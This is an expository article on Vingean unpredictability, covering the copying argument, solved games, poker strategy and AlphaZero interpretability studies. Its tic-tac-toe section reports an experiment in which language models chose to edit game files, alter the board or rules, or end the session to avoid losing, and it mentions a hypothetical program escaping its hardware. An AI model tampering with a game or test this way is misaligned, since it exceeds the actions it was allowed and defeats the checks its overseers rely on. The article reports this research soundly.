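# Limits on Vingean unpredictability from uneven capabilities and physical constraints

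## Why a smarter agent's actions are said to be unpredictable, and what the argument assumes

Vingean unpredictability is the inability to foresee the exact actions of an agent that is smarter than the predictor in the domain at hand. The idea comes up mostly in writing about artificial intelligence, where it affects how much designers could know in advance about what a system will do once it outperforms them. Its defenders argue that anyone who could foresee every move of a better player could make the same moves, and would then play equally well. Critics answer that real AI systems have uneven skills, work with limited resources and often face problems with only a few good solutions, so their methods may be foreseeable. How far the two sides disagree depends on what is being predicted and who is predicting it.

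Vingean unpredictability is named after Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician and science-fiction writer. In *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge*, he recalls planning a story in 1962, as a high-school senior, about the first man with a direct link between mind and computer. He never wrote it. When he tried something similar, the magazine editor John W. Campbell rejected it: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge came to think that writers meet this difficulty "every time we consider the creation of intelligences greater than our own". An author can say that a character has found a brilliant solution, but cannot describe a solution that the author is unable to find.

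Vinge (1993) extended this idea from fiction to forecasting in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He expected technology to produce superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and he wrote that science-fiction writers, who try to work out in detail what technology may do, already felt "an opaque wall across the future". The argument now named after him is much narrower than this claim about whole eras of history, and it is usually illustrated with chess.

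### The copying argument

Deep Blue was the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The copying argument starts by supposing that some weaker player can foresee its moves, and derives a contradiction:

1. The weaker player can name, in any position, the move that Deep Blue would make there.
2. The weaker player sits down at a board, asks at every turn what Deep Blue would do, and does it.
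3. The moves are now Deep Blue's moves, so the results against any opponent are Deep Blue's results.
4. A player with Deep Blue's results is as good as Deep Blue, which contradicts the description of that player as weaker.

*Vinge's Principle*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, concludes that anyone who writes a program that plays superhuman chess gives up the ability to predict its exact moves "without machine aid".

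A reader of the entry objected that a person could work through Deep Blue's program with pencil and paper to find its move. This is possible in principle, but the person would then be running the program, and could use the same method to play as well as Deep Blue, though too slowly for a tournament. The copying argument still holds, but only as a claim about predictors with particular tools and a particular amount of time.

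The argument also assumes that the predictor can carry out the predicted action. This holds in chess, where anyone who knows the right move can play it, but not in physical contests. A spectator can predict that a sprinter will run straight for the finish line at full speed and still be too slow to beat the sprinter.

The contradiction depends above all on the word "any" in the first step. A player who correctly predicts nine in ten of Deep Blue's moves can copy it for long stretches and then lose the game on a single bad guess. So someone can predict most of a better player's moves without playing as well.

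In *Unpredictability of AI*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019) extends the argument from chess to intelligence in general. He defines unpredictability as the inability to "precisely and consistently" predict which specific actions a system will take toward its goals, even when the goals are known. His proof is similar to the chess argument. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, the person could make the same decisions and would be as smart as the superintelligence, which is by definition smarter than any person. As in chess, this is a contradiction only if the person can predict all the decisions. Someone who predicts a superintelligence's answer to a sum has matched it only on that sum, and it can still be smarter overall. The proof therefore shows that a person will fail to predict some decisions, but not which ones or how many. Yampolskiy grants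 that better-than-random statistical forecasts remain possible, and presents his result as a limit on how good they can get.

### Why the outcome can be easier to foresee than the move

A beginner playing chess against Deep Blue has little idea what move it will make next but is sure who will win. An imaginary opponent, RandomBlue, helps explain how both can be true.

Suppose that before each of Deep Blue's turns, the beginner writes down a probability for every legal move. These probabilities can be well calibrated without much skill. White has 20 legal moves at the start of a game, and if the beginner gives each of them 5%, moves marked 5% will turn up 5% of the time. RandomBlue is a player that picks its moves at random according to these probabilities. The beginner's forecast for any single turn is the same for both players, but the beginner should expect to lose to Deep Blue and has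 a good chance against RandomBlue.

RandomBlue and Deep Blue differ in what their surprising moves imply about who will win. Suppose that in each position the beginner assigns a 2% probability to moves that seem to throw away the queen. Over 40 turns, RandomBlue has a 55% chance of making at least one such move, and the move will usually be the blunder it appears to be. If the beginner's probabilities are well calibrated, Deep Blue gives up its queen just as often, but it does so when its search has found something worth more than the queen. A surprising move should therefore make the beginner more hopeful against RandomBlue and less hopeful against Deep Blue.

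An observer can expect a stronger chess player to win without being able to predict its moves. This may seem to violate probability theory, because the rules are fully known and the moves determine the result, so beliefs about the moves should determine beliefs about the result. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, resolves the puzzle using the example of Stockfish 17, a current chess program. The rules determine which games are possible, but no human can trace them all, and a stronger player knows more about them. When such a player makes an unexpected move, the observer learns that the rules have a consequence the observer had missed, and revises the expected result accordingly. Only a mind that could follow every line of play to its end could work out the expected result from the move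 probabilities.

An observer can be confident about the result only if they know what the agent is trying to achieve and have grounds to think it stronger than whatever stands in its way. If Deep Blue plays a copy of itself, the observer can't predict the winner this way. The observer doesn't have to learn the goal from the designers, however. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* points out that if an agent's past actions kept leading to one describable kind of result, that result is probably the goal, and the observer can expect more of it without foreseeing any of the agent's actions.

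### Four things one may predict

"Predicting an agent" can mean at least four things, and the copying argument treats them very differently.

| Prediction | Meaning | Example for a chess program | Does the copying argument exclude it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact action | The particular move or step the agent takes | Knight to f3 on the next turn | Yes, if the predictor must be right every time |
| Method | The general kind of plan the agent uses | A known opening, followed by an attack on the king | No |
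| Bound | What the agent cannot do or will not achieve, whatever plan it chooses | The program will not knock over the board | No |
| Outcome | The end result of the agent's actions | The program wins | No |

A weak player can be right about many of a strong player's methods and still be unable to play as well, because knowing the method is too coarse a forecast to give the exact moves. Someone who knows that Deep Blue will play a certain opening and then attack the king still has to find the moves of the attack, which is where the difference in skill lies.

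Limits on what a smarter agent might do come more from knowledge of its surroundings than from knowledge of the agent. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written much of the literature on this subject, gives an example in *Cognitive uncontainability* (2015). A novice cannot imagine every move a strong program might make in a board game, but knows that it will not tip the board over. An agent that builds a smarter successor relies on the same kind of knowledge. It cannot list the successor's actions, so it must reason with general statements such as "whatever action the successor takes, the action will meet this condition". According to Arbital, the successor's actions should therefore appear only inside quantifiers, the logical phrases "for all" and "there exists".

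A predictor that lacks the relevant facts can fail to foresee an agent's methods, however clever the predictor is. Yudkowsky asks how people in the 11th century would judge two ways of cooling a house. They could understand running cold river water over the walls. But they would not recognise an air conditioner as a solution even while looking at a sketch of one, because they lack the physical facts that explain why it works. Yudkowsky calls an agent strongly uncontainable when it can win by such means.

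A predictor can be smarter than an agent overall and still be surprised by it. Yudkowsky notes that a program of lower overall ability may search through possibilities that people find hard to handle, and may surprise them there even while it performs worse than they do. He thinks most anecdotes about algorithms doing strange things are cases of this. An unexpected method is therefore weak evidence of superior intelligence.

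### Rich and closed domains

Whether missing facts matter depends on the domain. A domain is rich when it has too many possible strategies for the predictor to search and no known rules that safely exclude surprising results. It is closed when only the listed moves can affect the result. Size and closure are separate properties. Chess on paper is closed because only legal moves count, but it has far more lines of play than any person can examine.

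Defenders of Vingean unpredictability acknowledge an exception. According to Arbital, the expectation "may break down if the domain is extremely simple and sufficiently closed". Best play in such a domain may be common knowledge, as in tic-tac-toe, the standard example, and no agent can improve on it. Arbital's entry on the principle instead limits the claim to domains "complicated enough that perfect play is not possible". The two wordings differ on games for which a computer has worked out perfect play but no person can memorise it. Perfect play is possible in such a game, but an unaided human predictor does not know it. The first wording fits the copying argument better because that argument is about what the predictor knows.

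A game's rules are also easier to treat as a closed domain than the computer that runs the game. Yudkowsky imagines a game-playing program that switches its computer's transistors so that they act as a radio transmitter, gets onto the internet and pays a bystander to punch its human opponent. The scenario is fanciful and he gives it no probability, but it shows that "only legal moves matter" is an assumption about hardware and people as well as about the game. On this view, a simple game on a physical computer belongs to a richer domain than Go on paper. Anyone stating a bound therefore has to say whether it covers only the abstract game or also the physical system running it.

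### Doubts about Vinge's claim, and Yampolskiy's defence

In a 1998 set of comments on Vinge's essay, collected by the economist Robin Hanson, the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that he was "not at all sure" unpredictability would hold, even if superintelligence arrived. He noted that the claim was strong, because if nobody could know anything about the world after that point, nobody would have a reason to try to steer toward a good one.

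Bostrom made several predictions about superintelligence, which Yampolskiy quotes. A superintelligence would probably spread through space in a sphere that grows at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several independent agents competed, economic rationality would make parts of their behaviour predictable. Since people will build these systems and can influence their values, a forecaster could list a few plausible values and expect the world to settle into whatever state best serves one of them.

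These are mostly forecasts of outcomes, which are compatible with the copying argument. Bostrom added that a forecaster who knew the ruling value might still be unable to work out which physical arrangement would maximise it, so exact actions and many methods may remain unpredictable. His forecasts are less well supported than the beginner's forecast about Deep Blue, because the beginner knows that the program's goal is to win. Bostrom's forecaster has to guess what values the builders will choose and trust that they succeed in installing them, and Bostrom allowed that a serious mistake could produce a superintelligence with unintended values.

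In the same debate, the physicist Michael Nielsen suggested that forecasters could at least work on excluding possibilities, and that the laws of physics were one place to look for exclusions. In the terms used above, he was proposing to search for bounds. Hanson held that a mind with human-level powers of abstraction could understand higher minds at least in a general way, if perhaps slowly. Vinge replied that he had an intuition against this but no "killer argument". He then made the milder claim that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. This satisfied Hanson (1998), who accepted in *Singularity*, a mailing-list post that September, that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable".

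Yampolskiy wrote his defence two decades later and took these concessions into account. He devotes a section to what people can predict about intelligent systems, and cites Bostrom and Nielsen there without trying to refute them. He claims only that people can't precisely and consistently predict a smarter agent's specific actions, and their examples don't contradict this. He also cites a parallel from physics that supports them. Israeli and Goldenfeld studied cellular automata, grids of cells that change by simple rules, and found that some whose detailed behaviour can't be predicted by any shortcut still follow simpler rules at a coarse scale.

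Two of his supporting arguments are weaker than the main one. He invokes Rice's theorem, by which no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial behaviour. But the theorem applies to unintelligent programs as much as to intelligent ones, and it does not rule out proving something about a particular program. He also proposes, as a rule of thumb, that the amount of surprise should grow in proportion to the difference in intelligence between predictor and agent, but a small calculation gives reason to doubt this.

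### Clear best options and near-ties

In this illustrative model, a hypothetical agent must choose between two options, one of which is better by an amount g. The agent recognizes the better option and takes it. A predictor estimates the value of each option separately. Its errors are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and standard deviation s. It then predicts that the agent will take the option with the higher estimate.

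The estimated difference between the options has mean g. Its variance is the sum of the two error variances, 2s², so its standard deviation is s√2. The predictor names the right option whenever the estimated difference comes out positive, which happens with probability

Φ(g / (s√2)),

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. A predictor who acts on this estimate instead of copying the agent loses g whenever the estimate is wrong, so the average loss per decision is g multiplied by the chance of error.

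| Gap between the options | Chance of naming the agent's choice | Average loss from acting on one's own estimate |
|---|---|---|
| g = 3s | 98% | 0.05s |
| g = s | 76% | 0.24s |
| g = 0.1s | 53% | 0.05s |

When one option is far better than the other, even a predictor with crude judgement foresees the agent's choice almost every time. When the options are nearly tied, the forecast is hardly better than a coin toss, but a mistake does little harm. The predictor's weaker judgement matters most between these extremes, where the gap between the options is about as large as the predictor's error and the average loss is close to its maximum. So a move can be hard to foresee because the agent sees much further than the predictor, or merely because it does not matter which of two good moves the agent picks. Neither counting wrong forecasts nor applying Yampolskiy's rule of thumb distinguishes these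 cases. An agent may also be far more capable than the predictor and still be easy to predict, if the best option is obvious to everyone.

The figures also show that predicting most moves is much easier than predicting all of them. With a gap of 3s, the predictor gets all of 40 independent decisions right about half the time. If the gap is only s, it still gets about three in four decisions right, but it gets all 40 right less than once in 50,000 attempts. At that gap, the losses over 40 decisions add up to nearly 10s, enough to explain how a player who foresees most of an opponent's moves can be thoroughly beaten.

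The model leaves out cases like the air conditioner, where the predictor never thought of the option and so has no estimate for it at all. In the model, both options are on the predictor's list from the start. Such a list is complete by definition in a closed domain, but in a rich domain the predictor has to argue that nothing important is missing.

Critics raise three objections. The first is that AI systems have uneven capabilities, superhuman at some tasks and weak at others that people find no harder, so an observer who knows a system's profile can guess which methods it will rely on. The second is that plans require time, materials and information, and even a very intelligent agent cannot carry out a plan without the resources it needs. The third is that many fields have only a few good strategies, so a less intelligent observer may already know them all. Only this third objection, which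 corresponds to the large gap in the model, would allow forecasts of exact actions. The first two would allow forecasts of methods and bounds, which are compatible with the copying argument. The observer must know where the system is weak in the first case, what resources it has in the second, and that the list of good strategies is complete in the third.

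## Tic-tac-toe, checkers and poker: games whose best play is known

The objection that some fields have only a few good strategies is strongest for games whose best play someone has worked out. More intelligence cannot improve on the best possible moves, and an observer who knows those moves can predict them. Almost any adult can do this for tic-tac-toe. In larger games only a computer can, and in poker even an observer who knows the best strategy completely cannot predict the next action.

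### One safe reply in tic-tac-toe

If we number the squares 1 to 9, from left to right and top to bottom, the corners are 1, 3, 7 and 9 and the centre is 5. X opens in corner 1. O has eight replies, and seven lose. After any of those seven, X can make a threat that O has to block and then create two threats at once, only one of which O can block.

| O's reply | X plays | O must block at | X plays | X can now win at |
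|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 3 or 9 |
| 3 | 7 | 4 | 9 | 5 or 8 |
| 6 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 7 or 9 |
| 9 | 3 | 2 | 7 | 4 or 5 |

Replies at 4, 7 and 8 are mirror images of 2, 3 and 6 and lose in the same way. That leaves the centre, from which O can draw. An observer can therefore predict the reply of any competent player who wants to avoid losing, including one far more intelligent than any human. This is consistent with the copying argument, because the observer could have played the same move and nobody plays this game better than the observer.

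The certainty lasts for only one move, because once O has taken the centre, X can play any of the seven free squares and still draw if both sides play correctly. Best play determines the exact move only when one move is better than all the others.

More intelligence can also help against an opponent who makes mistakes. Every opening move in tic-tac-toe leads to a draw between perfect players, but a corner opening leaves the second player only one safe reply out of eight, while a centre opening leaves four. The corner is therefore the better choice for a player who hopes to beat a beginner. Knowing which moves are safe against a perfect opponent isn't enough to make this choice, because it depends on the errors a beginner is likely to make.

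### Checkers, where perfect play needs a computer

Game theorists call a game weakly solved when they know the result of perfect play and a strategy that achieves it from the starting position. A strong solution covers every position that can arise. Tic-tac-toe, which has 765 positions according to a news report by Kenneth Chang, is small enough for a strong solution. Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions. Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues announced a weak solution in *Checkers Is Solved* (2007), after a project that began in 1989.

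The programs that solved checkers worked from both ends of the game. Working backwards, they started with positions that have one piece on the board, where the result is obvious. They used those results to settle all positions with two pieces, then three, and so on up to ten, about 39 trillion positions in all. Working forwards from the opening, a search program followed lines of play until they reached a position in this database. The search could skip most positions, because a proof that one side can draw needs only one adequate answer to each of the opponent's moves. Even so, it examined roughly 10¹⁴ positions.

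The result was a draw, as grandmasters had conjectured for decades. The team also used human knowledge in the proof, starting the search from a "best" line of play in the checkers literature. When they later compared the main lines with published human analysis, they found only unimportant errors in the analysis. So experts had correctly predicted the outcome, and a good deal of the best play, before any computer confirmed it, but they could not always play that way. Even Marion Tinsley, whom the team considered the greatest player ever, occasionally made a losing oversight, though he lost only three games between 1950 and 1991.

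Because checkers has been solved, Chinook, the team's program, can get at least a draw against any opponent, however intelligent. We can know this without foreseeing the opponent's moves. In this sense, the objection is right that extra intelligence adds nothing.

The proof doesn't determine the exact moves a perfect player will make. It supplies one adequate reply where several may exist, so a different perfect player could choose another. It also doesn't always show how to win after the other side has made a losing mistake. The team stored only the top part of the proof because the whole would have taken up too much disk space, and the program needs about two minutes of new search to continue a line beyond that part. A person who wants to predict perfect checkers has to consult the program, and cannot easily learn the skill from it. The computer scientist Susan Epstein (2022) observed in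 *Playing for More than the Win* that Chinook's only explanation of why an alternative was wrong was "there's a better move".

### Chess endings that experts cannot follow

Nobody has solved chess, which the checkers team estimated to have between 10⁴⁰ and 10⁵⁰ positions. But researchers have solved its endings with up to seven pieces, counting the kings (Haque, 2021, *Road to Perfection*). They used the same backward method to build endgame tables that give the result and the best moves for every position they cover. In 2025 the free chess site Lichess added a large group of eight-piece positions, which take up 63 tebibytes (*Op1*).

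Some of the wins in these tables are very long. The chess news site ChessBase reported records of 262 moves with six pieces, 549 with seven, and 584 in a search of eight-piece endings without pawns, in *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview* (2022). According to its earlier article *Just one of 17,823,400,766 positions* (2002), White has to find 262 accurate moves to win the six-piece record position, and in most cases the slightest inaccuracy leads to an immediate draw. The tables assume perfect play and ignore the rule that lets either side claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, so tournament players would rarely get that far.

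Experts also miss single moves in much shorter endings. In the ninth game of the 1984 world championship match between Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov, Black reached a position with only one drawing move, a bishop retreat to the corner of the board. According to Lichess, this took about thirty years to establish conclusively, although the ending is one of the most famous ever played. Strong chess programs can make similar mistakes. In ChessBase's *Cooks and finds with 8 piece tablebases*, an engine running at full power rates Black as only slightly better in a position that the tables show to be a win.

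These cases qualify the earlier finding that a far better option is easy to foresee. In the 1984 ending, the right move draws and all others lose. Despite this large difference in value, the move was hard to identify because the analysts also made large errors in judging the position. The objection therefore holds only if the predictor can tell which strategies are good, even when there are few of them.

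Anyone with a phone can now look up the right move in that ending on the Lichess website, so a beginner who is allowed to use the tables can both predict a perfect player and play as well as one. But a winning player can aim either for the quickest checkmate or for the quickest capture or promotion that leaves a simpler win. These aims sometimes require different moves, so an observer also has to know which aim the player has chosen.

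### Poker, where the best strategy is partly random

In checkers and chess, both players see the whole board. Poker players hide their cards, which gives them a reason to act at random. A simplified hand shows why. The pot contains $2, and one player may bet $1 more. That player's cards are equally likely to be certain winners or certain losers. The opponent cannot tell which, and must call or fold if the player bets.

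If the player never bluffs, the opponent can safely fold to every bet, and strong hands earn nothing extra. If the player always bluffs, the opponent can profit by always calling. Let q be the share of bets that are bluffs. An opponent who calls wins $3 with probability q and loses $1 with probability 1 − q, for an average gain of

3q − (1 − q) = 4q − 1.

This is zero when q = 1/4, so the opponent does equally well with either response. The player reaches this share by betting every strong hand and one in three weak hands, chosen at random.

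An observer who knows this strategy and can see the player's cards can still say only that the player has a one-in-three chance of betting on a weak hand. A more intelligent observer does no better, unless they can also predict the randomising device. So although anyone who can predict every move can play equally well by copying them, an equally good player may be unable to predict the moves. This kind of unpredictability is therefore not evidence that the player is smarter than the observer.

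The same reasoning applies to heads-up limit hold'em, a two-player form of Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes and a limited number of raises. In *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*, Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017) describe a nearly perfect strategy that they first announced in 2015. Their program, Cepheus, computed a probability for every available action at each of the game's roughly 3 × 10¹⁴ decision points. To find these probabilities, it played against itself for 1,579 rounds, shifting towards actions that would have earned more in earlier rounds.

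An opponent who knew Cepheus's strategy and never made a mistake would win, on average, less than a thousandth of a big blind (the game's unit of stakes) per hand. Bowling and colleagues calculated that someone could play 200 hands an hour, twelve hours a day, for seventy years and still be unable to show reliably that Cepheus was imperfect. As with checkers, this limits what any opponent can achieve within the rules.

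Many of Cepheus's actions are nearly certain despite the randomness. As dealer, it merely matches the existing bet on its first action only 0.06% of the time. Most experts already thought this play was a mistake, so they had foreseen that part of its method. They were less successful at foreseeing how rarely it would make the last allowed raise in the first round. Some strong players do this with many hands, while Cepheus as dealer does so less than 0.01% of the time even with a pair of aces. Other optimal strategies may use different probabilities, so an observer can't assume that every perfect player will behave like Cepheus.

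Cepheus is almost impossible to beat, but it does not win as much as it could against a weak opponent. Polaris, a program that narrowly won a match against human professionals in 2008, lost to Cepheus by about 22 thousandths of a big blind per hand. An opponent designed to exploit Polaris's weaknesses would have won about 235 thousandths per hand. A smarter agent could have good reason to abandon the solved strategy against a fallible opponent, as with the corner opening in tic-tac-toe, and someone who knew only the solution could not predict what the agent would do instead.

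### Real games can be won off the board

All of these results treat the games as closed domains, which Yudkowsky calls "logical" games in *Logical game*. Real players have more options. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* lists ways to win a chess game without playing better chess, such as annoying or drugging the opponent, bribing the referees, or switching pieces when nobody is looking. It argues that nearly every real problem is similarly open, or might be as far as anyone knows, because most things in the world affect many others.

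The entry restates "almost all" and "might be" more precisely. According to Arbital, if a superintelligence has more options than a device that only reports whether mathematical statements are provable, people should give at least a one-in-three chance that they cannot anticipate its strategies. This is more modest than the title suggests, and the entry, which is marked as unfinished, does not derive the number. It also acknowledges that a physical connection isn't always usable. A pebble thrown on Earth exerts a gravitational pull on the Moon, but an agent seems to have no way to exploit this.

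Most of the listed tricks are also familiar to people, so an observer who expects cheating can add bribery and switched pieces to the list of possible methods. The observer can no longer be sure that the list is complete, but may still foresee what the agent does.

Malmqvist (2025), in *Winning at All Cost*, tested whether language models would go outside the rules of tic-tac-toe. Each model received a written description of a game in which O held squares 1, 3 and 5, X held 2, 4 and 6, and the model had to move as X. O threatened to complete both diagonals, so all three legal moves lost against a perfect opponent. The description also listed other available actions, including reading and editing the game's files and ending the session. Each model answered once, saying what it would do, and no action was carried out.

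Malmqvist tried six versions of the instructions with OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini and DeepSeek's R1. The table gives the share of answers in which the model chose to edit a file.

| Instruction to the model | o1 | o3-mini | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Aim to win | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| Never consider a move that would lose | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Do anything to succeed | 28% | 62% | 36% |
| Be an "evil" player who aims to win | 11% | 75% | 48% |
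| Always find a creative way to win | 63% | 80% | 81% |

Most of these edits changed the record of the board, and a few changed the game's rules or weakened the opponent's program. When told never to consider a losing move, the models usually did not tamper with anything, but in 51% to 66% of answers they chose to end the session, which also avoids losing the game.

The experiment is weak evidence about what models would do in a real game. The models only stated an intention, and telling them that they could edit the files may have prompted them to think of tampering. Malmqvist also had no human comparison group. Still, the results show how much a forecast can depend on which options the forecaster considers. A forecaster who considered only the rules of tic-tac-toe would have expected a legal move every time and been wrong in 37% of cases. After reading the full description, they would have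 known that editing files was possible and could have guessed from the instructions when it was likely.

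## Chess engines: how much of superhuman play experts can foresee

Chess is unsolved apart from its endings, so nobody can look up the best move earlier in the game. But people have studied chess for centuries, and chess engines now play far better than any human. Chess is therefore a test of how much of a stronger player's behaviour experts can foresee in a domain they know well but have not mastered.

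Ted Sanders, in *What can superintelligent ANI tell us about superintelligent AGI?*, argues that experts can foresee a good deal of superhuman chess play. (ANI is artificial narrow intelligence, which covers a single field such as chess, and AGI is artificial general intelligence.) His main example is AlphaZero, a chess engine that the AI company DeepMind revealed in 2017. It learned only by playing against itself, without seeing human games, and in less than a day it could beat Stockfish, then the champion engine. Sanders would bet his life savings that AlphaZero could win 100 games before all the world's grandmasters, working together on one move a day, won one.

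According to Sanders, the engine mostly played a familiar kind of chess. It rediscovered openings that people have played for hundreds of years, and its neural network computed many of the quantities that human players consider, such as the balance of material (which pieces each side has left). Experts can make sense of most of its moves straight away, and of many others after playing out a few continuations. It also lost 24 of 1,200 games against Stockfish, and Sanders expects that a grandmaster would beat it if it started without its queen. He thinks its main lessons for human players were to push the h-pawn a little more often and to worry less about giving up pawns to restrict the opponent's pieces.

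Sanders compares this with the history of geography. Greek philosophers thought the Earth was a sphere, which was roughly right, and Newton later refined this to an ellipsoid. He expects the same of a general superintelligence. If asked how to make more paperclips, it would mostly recommend what managers already know, such as buying good equipment and putting factories near sources of energy. He makes a similar forecast for fusion power. These are forecasts of methods, so they don't conflict with the copying argument.

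### Human concepts inside the network

*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) tests whether AlphaZero's neural network had learned human concepts. The network suggests moves and estimates who will win. AlphaZero combines it with a search that tries out continuations, but the paper studies only the network.

They defined a concept as any formula that assigns a number to a chess position. A simple one gives 1 if a player still has both bishops and 0 otherwise, and a more complicated one scores how freely the pieces can move. They took many of these formulas from Stockfish 8, an engine programmed with human chess knowledge, and added 116 of their own. For each concept and each of the network's 20 layers, they looked for a weighted sum of the layer's activity that would estimate the concept's value. They fitted these sums, called probes, on up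 to 100,000 positions from human games and tested them on 30,000 others.

For concepts that vary continuously, they measured success by

r² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the average).

A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. In a 2021 preprint, McGrath and colleagues report that probes of AlphaZero's network predicted Stockfish's overall judgement of a position with a score above 0.75 from the tenth layer onwards, once the network had trained for 64,000 steps. Probes of an untrained network generally did badly, so AlphaZero must have acquired this information by playing. The researchers also tried to reproduce AlphaZero's estimate of who was winning from piece counts alone, and the resulting piece values were close to those that beginners learn.

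This supports Sanders's claim about concepts, but it shows only that the network's activity correlates with them. The network might be using something else that usually accompanies a concept. For many concepts, the probes stopped improving around the tenth layer, and most of the patterns found in later layers remain unexplained. Those later layers may determine the move. Someone who knows that a player cares about king safety and material still has to work out how the player weighs them in a particular position.

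### Familiar openings and an unpredictable choice

The evidence that AlphaZero rediscovered human openings is stronger. When White opens by moving the king's pawn two squares, Black has 20 legal replies, four of which have long been popular with human players. The untrained network gave these four a combined probability of 20%, the same as random choice. After 60,000 of its million training steps, the figure had risen to about 80%. So an expert who knew only that AlphaZero was strong could have written a short list of replies that probably included its choice.

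Choosing one move from such a list can be much harder. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times, changing only the random starting point, and compared the networks' preferences in the Ruy Lopez, one of the most important openings in top-level play. Black's two main third moves are the Berlin defence, which brings out a knight, and a one-square advance of the a-pawn. Many experts consider them equally good.

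| Training run | Berlin defence | a-pawn advance | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5% | 89.2% | 94.7% |
| 2 | 92.8% | 2.0% | 94.8% |
| 3 | 88.9% | 4.6% | 93.5% |
| 4 | 7.7% | 85.8% | 93.5% |

A forecaster who doesn't know which run produced the network can name both moves and cover about 94% of the probability. If allowed only one, the forecaster does best with the Berlin defence, which averages 49%. More skill at chess would not help, because the two moves are about equally good and the choice depends on an accident of training. (These are the network's preferences before it searches, so the move it finally plays could differ.)

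The same opening shows that a forecaster's success depends on when they live. For many years, experts thought the Berlin defence slightly worse than the a-pawn advance. They changed their minds after Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of McGrath's co-authors, promoted the Berlin. An expert from the earlier period would have expected the a-pawn advance and might have taken the second and third runs for failures. AlphaZero's openings look familiar today partly because human players had found them before it was built.

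### Positions in which grandmasters miss the move

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas that AlphaZero uses and human players lack. They began with positions where two versions of the program, one clearly stronger, preferred different moves. For each position, they compared the continuation AlphaZero chose with others its search had rejected, and looked for a pattern in the network's activity that distinguished the chosen one.

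A pattern counted as a concept only if it could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero's network, which before the teaching agreed with the final version on less than a fifth of the test positions. This requirement removed 97.6% of the candidates. The pattern also had to be easier to reconstruct from AlphaZero's games than from human games, which removed 27.1% of the rest.

Four grandmasters, including current and former world champions, then tried to find the best moves in positions that illustrated these concepts. After studying AlphaZero's moves and calculations for those positions, they tried a new set based on the same concepts. The table shows how often they chose AlphaZero's move.

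| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The 25% doesn't estimate how often grandmasters would foresee AlphaZero's moves in an ordinary game, because the researchers deliberately looked for difficult ideas, starting from positions on which even two versions of AlphaZero disagreed. The grandmasters were also trying to find the best move rather than guess AlphaZero's, and a good move that differed from AlphaZero's counted as a mistake.

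The grandmasters' improvement is some evidence that people can learn AlphaZero's methods from a few examples. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. However, the experiment had only four participants and no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's answers. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lesson may have prompted the grandmasters to look for stranger moves in general, but consider this less likely for players who already do so routinely.

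### Explaining a move and predicting it

In one of the puzzles, White had to decide where to put a bishop. The grandmaster moved it directly to e3. AlphaZero moved it further along the same diagonal, to g5, so that Black would push a pawn to h6 to drive it away, and then moved it back to e3. The pawn on h6 leaves Black's king more vulnerable, which justifies a detour that looks like a wasted move. In one continuation AlphaZero calculated, White later gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop. This sacrifice gives White the better position if Black's pawn is on h6, but loses otherwise.

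The grandmaster had failed to predict the bishop move, but after seeing AlphaZero's calculations, called it "clever" and explained its purpose. The move was therefore comprehensible by Sanders's definition, which requires experts to be able to give the pros and cons that make a move a leading candidate, but not to say why it is better than the other candidates. If three moves met this standard on every turn, an expert could make sense of whichever one AlphaZero played, but might guess it only one time in three. Over 40 turns, there would be 3⁴⁰, or about 10¹⁹, different sequences of comprehensible moves.

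Explaining an engine's move is easier than predicting it because the expert already knows which move to examine. A predictor has to think of the move and then judge it better than the alternatives. In the 2023 preprint by Schut and colleagues, grandmasters who had studied AlphaZero's play often mentioned its move in their written comments but chose a different one. One rejected a pawn advance because Black could answer with a rook move that kept an extra pawn or piece. AlphaZero's search included the same reply, but it evaluated the rook as badly placed and kept advancing the pawn. The grandmasters would probably have scored higher if they had been allowed to name two or three moves.

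A good explanation of a move is also weak evidence that an expert could have foreseen it, because a strong player can find reasons for many moves, including bad ones. A stricter test would show experts two plausible moves and ask which one AlphaZero played.

### From one move to forty

Researchers can also compare human players with engines by counting how often a player chooses the move an engine ranks highest. The computer scientist Kenneth Regan has developed statistical models for this comparison. In *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, Regan and Haworth use a strong engine as a "relatively omniscient" guide to the quality of human moves. They describe each skill level with two numbers, one for sensitivity to differences between moves and one for consistency, and fit them to large sets of tournament games. Such a model gives a probability for each legal move, which researchers can use to calculate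 how often a player is expected to choose the engine's top move.

The rate at which human players' moves match an engine's measures prediction only indirectly. Some agreements are trivial, as when both recapture a piece, and some disagreements are between moves of almost equal value. Someone trying to predict the engine could also allow for its habits instead of choosing the move they prefer. McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020) note that AI systems often approach problems differently from people. Regan, Biswas and Zhou, in *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess*, found that players make larger errors when either side has a bigger advantage, and that this effect is much stronger for people than for computers. So a human player's own choice is probably a worse guide to the engine's move in a one-sided position than in a balanced one.

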